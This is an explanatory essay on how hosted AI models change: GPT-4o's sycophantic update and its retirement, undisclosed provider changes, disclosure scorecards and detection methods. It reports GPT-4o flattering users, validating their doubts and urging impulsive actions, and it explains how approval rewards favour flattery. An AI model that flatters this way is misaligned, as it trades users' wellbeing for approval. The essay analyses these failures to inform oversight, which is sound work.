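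The information may not exist because nobody kept suitable records of the old version, or it may exist only in technical documents that the clinician never sees. A clinician who has the right document may still be unable to use it, because it is too technical or there is no time to read it during an emergency. These problems can arise even when the maker announces every update. They are worse when a provider changes a model without telling anyone, as some providers of hosted AI have done.

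Ferrario and Hatherley propose that makers tell users about a change only when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the device. They reject reporting every small change because users would soon stop reading the notices. They also reject stopping updates, since devices would gradually become less suited to the patients and equipment around them. A threshold is sensible, but someone still has to set it, and a change in average accuracy is a poor guide.

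An invented example shows why. A clinician works through 100 cases with the old model, which gets 90 right. The model gets every case of one type wrong, such as scans of patients with a metal implant, and these cases account for all ten of its errors. The clinician can recognise this type, so he or she overrides the model on all ten and gets eight right. Together they get 98 cases right.

The maker then releases a new model that scores 93 on its own, three more than the old one. It makes only two errors on the implant cases, but five on other cases that the old model got right. The clinician doesn't know that the model now makes different errors, so they keep overriding it on the ten implant cases and accepting its answers on the other 90.

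| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers on the 10 implant cases | 0 | 8 |
| Model's correct answers on the other 90 cases | 90 | 85 |
| Model's total on its own | 90 | 93 |
| Clinician's correct answers on the 10 implant cases | 8 | 8 |
| Team's total | 98 | 93 |

The team's score has fallen five points although the model's rose three. The model's improvement on the implant cases does not help the team, because the clinician ignores the model there. The five new errors all go uncorrected, because they are in cases where the clinician has learnt to trust the model. Telling the clinician to stop overriding the model would not help either, since the team would then score 93, the same as the model. The clinician needs to know where the new errors are. If they were as easy to recognise as the old ones and the clinician corrected four of the five, the team would score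 97.

A notice that accuracy had risen from 90 to 93 per cent would be true but would not prevent this loss, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the loss. Some questions in FDA's guidance could help. The agency asks makers whether people need to use the device as part of the test, whether users will see the version number alongside each result, and whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new model and report any clinically meaningful differences. Such a report would be especially useful because it would show clinicians actual cases in which the answer had changed. But FDA offers these as questions to consider, and not all of them will apply to every device.

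In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked people to decide whether products on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system. The participants learnt from experience when the advice was wrong. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the person and the system perform worse together if it introduced errors that conflicted with what the person had learnt. The participants were not clinicians and the task was artificial, so the experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how large the effect would be in a hospital.

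The same researchers proposed measuring compatibility as the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. In the invented example this is 85 out of 90, or about 94 per cent. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They then added a training penalty for cases that the new model got wrong and its predecessor had got right. This made updates more compatible, though too large a penalty makes the new model somewhat less accurate.

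A maker could include such a measure in a change control plan and set a limit on new errors alongside the targets for sensitivity and specificity. It would have to choose the limit carefully, because if the old model was right about some cases for bad reasons, a strict limit could preserve those flaws in the new model and lead it to misdiagnose patients whom a better model would have diagnosed correctly.

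## An update released, reversed and later retired: GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. For nearly 15 months it was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. OpenAI hosts the model, so it could change it for everyone at once. In April 2025 the company released an update that caused the model to flatter people, and reversed it within days. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some users had campaigned for months to keep it.

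### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of the April update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. Engineers start from a base model and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave.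 The engineers decide how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback and memory and to add fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through excessive flattery or agreement. Besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI.

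### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release:

- Offline tests put fixed sets of questions to the model, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered answers about suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length to judge whether it behaved as it should.
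- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and use with those of other users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested on users the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

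The expert testers were less happy, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off. It adds that sycophancy was not explicitly part of their hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees also told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, the staff best placed to notice the fault had identified it before release.

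OpenAI released an update that had good scores but that some testers disliked, and later called this the wrong decision. It had no release test for sycophancy, which might have supported the testers, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

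### From release to rollback in five days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's messages. Changing the prompt is quick but affects a model's answers less than retraining does.

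The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. By late Tuesday all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI could act much faster than Tesla had with its Autopilot remedy, because it ran every copy of the model that ChatGPT users had access to and had kept an earlier version that still worked.

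A host that rolls back a model has to restore an old version whole, and every version available to OpenAI had something wrong with it. The company went back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

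A rollback also could not undo what people had done on the model's advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and the cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. OpenAI had almost complete control over the model but was poorly placed to find out, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

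### Why a reward for approval favours flattery

A user can tell immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but may need months to discover that it was bad advice. A thumbs-up therefore measures pleasantness much better than the quality of the advice. This does no harm as long as other signals outweigh the thumbs-up.

In an invented example, someone asks about a weak business plan, and training scores two possible answers out of ten. A frank answer gets 8 from the main reward signal and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 5.8. If approval counts for half, the scores are 6.5 and 7, so training favours flattery. The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than about 43 per cent. Engineers could pass that point without intending to, especially if several changes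 each shift the balance a little.

The A/B test could not correct this because it also relied on ratings, immediate preferences and how often people came back. A model that had learnt to please users would do well in it. The offline tests could miss the problem too, since a frank model and a flattering one that are equally good at mathematics get the same score on a mathematics test. OpenAI did test the combined model, not just each change separately, but this helps only if some test measures the quality that the combination has damaged. The remaining check was the expert testers, who had no power to block the release.

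### New release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to doing so even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and an A/B test looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned early trials to get direct feedback from volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

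OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, and a model trained this way may learn to flatter in ways the score misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that it becomes more dangerous if people no longer notice it.

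Outside tests support part of the claim. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also kept extending its own tests, which by October 2025 included one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

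Better training alone could have improved the models, so these results do not show whether OpenAI would now block a popular update because its testers objected. The commercial pressure to release such an update remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

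### Removed, restored and removed again

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. From September, OpenAI could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model regardless of which model the user had selected, so even subscribers did not always get GPT-4o's answers.

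On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Existing conversations moved to newer models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers could still use it through the API, the interface for building models into their own products.

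OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. According to the company, newer models now had better personalities and let users adjust the tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

The 0.1 per cent figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, that total includes the many free users who could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1 per cent could be a lot of people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. That share would be 800,000, although the number who used GPT-4o on any one day was presumably lower.

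### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 381 accounts on X during the first wave of protest, in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with some overlap between the two groups. One user had named the model Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model. Another used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

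Users objected to the lack of choice itself. Of the posts that mentioned it, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Lai found the highest rate, about half, in posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said there was no adequate replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42 per cent called for access. These percentages are provisional because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it classified the reasons, in a sample of 200. Both studies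 also cover only people who posted under a protest hashtag, so they cannot measure how common these views were among ChatGPT users.

Many protesters complained that the newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each five times on GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge gave each of the 2,100 replies a score out of ten.

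| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice best left to professionals. In a scenario where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the danger early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

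This is useful evidence about safety, but it does not show that the protesters were wrong about what they had lost. Most empathy scores were near the top of the scale, which makes differences hard to detect, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o as the default. A scripted ten-turn conversation also leaves out the months of shared history that many users valued. People who used GPT-4o for work had learnt how it behaved and when to trust it, and even a better successor would have made some of that knowledge useless.

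### Should users be able to keep an old version?

The central control that made a quick rollback possible also let OpenAI remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT against some users' wishes. Those users could still look for it in the API or in products other companies had built on it, but only for as long as OpenAI allowed. Lai argues that protesters had no real way to leave, because ChatGPT was central to their work or study and they saw their companion as inseparable from it. Protest was, in Lai's view, the only response left. That is a good argument for giving users some right to a transition, particularly if they have built their work around a model the provider encouraged them to use.

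Keeping an old model running is expensive, because the provider has to reserve computers for it, maintain it and test its safeguards against new kinds of misuse. OpenAI has retired several models from ChatGPT since GPT-5 came out, and serving all of them indefinitely would take resources away from the models that most people use. This is a good reason not to keep every version for ever, but a weaker one for giving only about two weeks' notice. Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice before a model stops accepting requests, according to AI Central's newsletter *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). A similar period would have given ChatGPT users more time to compare GPT-4o with its successors and adapt their work.

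There is also a safety case for retiring GPT-4o. It was more sycophantic than GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and missed more signs of crisis in Keeman and Keeman's. The people most reluctant to give it up may include some of those it could harm most. Their attachment also makes an unsafe model harder to withdraw. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. In August 2025, protests brought GPT-4o back within days.

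However, OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its retirement announcement, and it left GPT-4o in the API. If it considered the model too risky for the public, it would also have had to ask whether other companies should offer it to their users. The evidence supports moving vulnerable people to a safer model, but it is less clear that every adult who used GPT-4o for writing or brainstorming had to lose it too. A provider cannot always tell these groups apart, so any rule would probably leave some users worse off.

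A longer transition would help people who need time to adapt their work, but it would do little for someone who thinks of the model as a friend, because any end date means losing it. In Wu's collection, 976 posts asked for more lasting solutions, such as preserved versions or published weights. Publishing the weights would let people keep GPT-4o for as long as they liked, but OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw it.

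Preserving old versions in the API is a more cautious compromise, because OpenAI would keep the weights and could still block misuse. It requires a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that developers can call by its identifier. This option is incomplete for GPT-4o. In March 2025 developers could reach the version then used in ChatGPT through an alias, a stable name that a provider can point to different snapshots. OpenAI planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot as well. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026, and that by August 2026 its newest GPT-4o snapshot was still from November 2024. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but not the later version that ChatGPT users had fought to keep.

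## One model name, many models: undisclosed changes to hosted AI

Developers who build on a hosted model call it by name. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Programs that used the name kept working without changes to their code. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records large differences between some of the releases. The first raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 63.9 to 77.6 per cent. The third merged the chat model with a separate one for programming, and the eighth fixed faults such as replies that mixed Chinese and English.

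In this case "deepseek-chat" was the alias and each release was a snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. DeepSeek announced its changes, so they were not silent updates, but a developer who never read the log could easily have missed all ten. The log's January 2025 entry introduces "deepseek-reasoner" as the name of the new R1 model, then mistakenly tells developers to use that name to reach V3.

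A model name that includes a version number can also refer to different models over time. "deepseek-v4-flash" referred to a preview model from April 2026, a retrained one from 31 July, and V4.1 Flash from September. DeepSeek also planned to send requests for its larger V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, at a much lower price. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collected developers' objections. One did not want to test a new model on live customers. Another, who ran education software, had to review the safety of its content again whenever the model changed. DeepSeek then kept V4 Pro available, "in response to user demand".

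Aliases suit people who always want the newest model. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed its alias "chat-latest" to the latest model in ChatGPT. It recommended that developers use its GPT-6 models for finished products instead. OpenAI confusingly called the alias a "snapshot" in its notice.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but other parts of a hosted system also affect its answers, such as the system prompt and classifiers that filter content. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions in its system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI's own API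 does not have that filter, so the same model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it.

Providers can also change the routing, which determines the server or model that handles a request, and the computing budget, which limits how long a model reasons before it answers. A host can save memory by lowering the numerical precision, storing each weight with fewer digits, but this can alter some answers.

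Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two accounts of the effects of such changes. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. On 5 August the company began mistakenly sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

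The second fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how the model chose tokens, the small pieces of text it writes. For each token, a model calculates how probable every candidate is. Parts of Anthropic's system did this at different numerical precisions and could rank different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token was sometimes dropped altogether. Engineers had put in a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, thinking they had fixed the cause, and this exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

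Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. On 12 September Anthropic announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had found the causes, and it published the full explanation five days later. For several weeks these changes were silent updates that nobody had intended. A rule that requires providers to report changes in behaviour cannot help until the provider notices them.

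The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers the spring of 2026 and mainly concerns Claude Code, a programming tool built on the company's models. Three changes made it worse:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It told users about this in the product and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
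- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

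None of these changes affected the API. An outside laboratory testing the models through the API would have found nothing wrong, while programmers using Claude Code got worse results. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The faults it describes are consistent with this claim, but customers cannot verify it.

### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much outsiders can find out about such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. The questions cover version names, change logs, model retirement, safety evaluations and whether outsiders can repeat or monitor a test. Four more questions apply to seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that run models from several developers.

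One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. Each of the more than 270 rows of evidence includes a source, a date and the relevant passage. The second author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the companies independently. The researchers searched specifically for counterexamples on questions where every company had scored zero.

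The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful than the total, which is a rough measure because it combines very different things. Giving long notice before retiring a model can earn up to three points, while letting outsiders check which model they are using earns one.

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
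| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that developers can keep using | 5 |
| Terms of service permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Safety evaluation names a snapshot that developers can call | 1 |
| Outsiders can confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Content policy applies to a particular model version | 0 |

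OpenAI's GPT-5 is well documented but still fails these tests. Its system card, the safety report published with the model, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". But developers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not specify which of them OpenAI tested. Someone who finds that a snapshot refuses fewer dangerous requests than the card reports cannot tell whether the snapshot has changed or OpenAI tested a different model.

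Anthropic came closest. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and developers can call that snapshot by name. But some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, though those figures may not describe the model on sale.

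Chatbot users learn even less than developers. None of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Providers can also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon planned to offer it for another 143 days.

The scorecard measures only what companies disclose, so a low score may reflect poor documentation at a company that changes its models carefully. Meta's score is less certain because its API was at times open only to people on a waiting list. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text says four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the score beside it is three out of nine. It calls Cohere the highest scorer, although OpenAI has one point more. Cohere leads only as a percentage, because two questions about chatbots did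 not apply to it and its maximum was therefore 35. These inconsistencies are too small to affect the main finding, which is based on the two zeros at the bottom of the table.

### Tying a safety test to a file

A cryptographic hash could close part of this gap. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string under a sound hash function. A provider could use one as follows:

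1. It puts the finished weights and the settings needed to run them into one package, and computes the package's hash.
2. The evaluators compute the hash of the package they received, test the model and print the hash in their report.
3. The provider attaches the hash of the package it is running to every answer that it sends through the API.
4. A customer compares the two strings. If they differ, the report is about another package.

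According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available under their hashes. A researcher can record the hash next to a test result and ask for the same version a year later. Replicate's system shows that fixed identifiers are practical, at least for a company that hosts models for others. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample.

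Abraham and Bucknall go further and argue that the researcher can verify that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. That is true only if the researcher trusts Replicate or can obtain the package and compute its hash. In the third step above, the customer sees only a string that the provider sent. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and keep sending the old string. For an open-weight model, anyone can check that the hash matches the published file, but they can't check that the host used that file to produce a particular answer.

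Cryptographers have worked on proofs that would show which model produced each answer. Chauvin and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A later method, TOPLOC, requires much less computation but still needs the provider's cooperation.

A hash of the weights also does not cover the system prompt, the classifiers or the routing, so it would have stayed the same throughout both of Anthropic's episodes. A provider could hash these other parts separately and publish the hashes. It could do this for a secret system prompt if it added a long random number before hashing, so that nobody could test guesses at the prompt. Customers would then know when the prompt had changed without being able to read it. They would not know whether the change mattered, because correcting a comma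 alters the hash as thoroughly as removing a safety rule.

### Looking for changes from outside

Customers who can't inspect a model can still ask it the same questions at intervals. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used this method to compare the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, the model's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

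The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", whatever the number. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100 per cent on this test and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can do the mathematics. A later edition of the study added numbers that were not prime and found a smaller fall, from 84 to 51 per cent. It attributed this partly to the June version reasoning step by step less often when asked to. The test therefore measured a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability, although such a change can still break a product that depends on the old behaviour. OpenAI openly offered the two versions as different snapshots, so the study did not uncover a silent update.

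Testing a model's abilities is also an expensive way to detect changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead look for questions that the model is about equally likely to answer in two or more ways. A model gives each possible next token a score, z, and chooses a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice.

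In a hypothetical example, two tokens have equal scores and the model chooses each half the time. An update then raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to about 51 per cent, and a tester would need many thousands of requests to be sure of the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99 per cent. If the scores had started a full point apart, the model would have chosen the leading token practically every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the update, and the tester would have seen no change.

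Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers round the scores, and the researchers found ties at about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched (an endpoint is one model at one host). They send short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each of five such inputs. At every later check, they send each input three times and compare the new answers with the record.

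Five inputs are much better than one. An unchanged model gives the same answer to an evenly tied input three times running in a quarter of checks. If the inputs behave independently, this happens with all five in only about one check in a thousand. When the researchers altered small open models, their method ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 90 per cent of the time, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that uses only the model's text did so 61 per cent of the time at a similar cost, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

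The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They could match one directly to Together AI's public change log, which showed that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The rest have no confirmed explanation.

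An earlier survey by some of the same researchers found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in a little over four months, using the token probabilities that some providers return with their answers. None of the changes was at OpenAI, and 34 affected open-weight models. Even when a model's weights are public, customers evidently cannot be sure what a commercial host is running. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

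Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a fault. Intermittent problems are also hard to catch. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, a check of 15 requests would have had about an 11 per cent chance of including a misrouted one. In the worst hour the chance would have been about 93 per cent, but a few odd answers could still have been mistaken for random variation.

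*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a provider secretly sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. It looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce, because honest changes to settings tend to shift all the answers together. A provider could defeat some of these tests by recognising them and handling them differently from other requests, but would risk a scandal if caught.

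Testing a hosted model may also breach the provider's terms. Six of the nine companies in the scorecard prohibit benchmarking or restrict work on competing products broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, despite its good marks for openness. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause restricting work on competing products, and benchmarking was one of the reasons, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests by academics and auditors, who are best able to find silent updates but otherwise risk losing their accounts.

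### When a provider should announce a change

Abraham and Bucknall object that rules on AI refer to "material" or "substantial" changes, as EU law does, but rarely define them by how the system behaves. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when results on a set of benchmarks move by more than a fixed amount, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous capability appears. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
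- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the computing budget. It must log the change publicly within a fixed time, whatever the effect.

The first two depend on the choice of tests. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update scored well, and a capability trigger would have caught the flattery only if the tests had measured it. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code passed weeks of tests before a broader set revealed the harm. Providers may also learn to do well on the fixed questions while their models change in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest rotating the questions or keeping some secret. They offer their numerical thresholds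 only as illustrations.

The component trigger is the most practical of the three, because the provider doesn't have to know what a change will do before reporting it. Anthropic's prompt change would have appeared in the log whether or not any test had found a problem. A log of routing changes might have helped users and engineers connect the surge in complaints on 29 August 2025 with the new traffic settings. Anthropic admits that it did not make this connection at once. The proposal's list of components would need to be longer, though, because it omits the code that selects tokens and the numerical precision of the calculation, which caused the third of Anthropic's faults that summer.

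Providers have reasons not to disclose everything. A log costs money to keep and gives regulators and litigants more to examine. System prompts and routing rules may be trade secrets. Providers also sometimes change a model because somebody has found a way around its safeguards, and a detailed notice could show attackers the weakness, perhaps while other products still have it. These are good reasons to withhold the content of some changes, at least for a while, but much weaker reasons to hide that a classifier changed on a particular day. Medical device makers in the United States already have a similar compromise, in which the public summaries of their change control plans can leave out trade secrets.

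A more serious difficulty is that a large provider may adjust its routing or classifiers so often that customers would soon ignore the notices, as Ferrario and Hatherley warned about medical devices. Providers could record every change in a log that customers' software reads automatically, and notify people only when a change crosses one of the other two thresholds. Only two of the nine companies in the scorecard publish a change log in such a format.

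Customers would still have to trust that the log was complete, but outside tests could help them check. A test can show when a model changed but not why. An accurate log gives the reason, as Together AI's did for the Mistral model. If a test found a lasting change on a day with no log entry, customers could ask the provider what changed that day.

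## A model withdrawn worldwide in a day: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 12 June 2026, three days after it went on sale. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. OpenAI, by contrast, chose for itself when to retire GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter, after more than two weeks of negotiations.

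### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is very good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This ability can help defenders repair their systems or criminals break into them.

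Anthropic therefore sold the model widely as Fable 5, with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both arrangements are forms of structured access. Anthropic controls Mythos 5 largely by choosing who can use it, but it knows little about Fable 5's users, so it has to judge each request.

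### What the classifiers block

Fable 5's classifiers block requests and answers that look like harmful cyber work. Since the model's return, Anthropic has told the user when this happens and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

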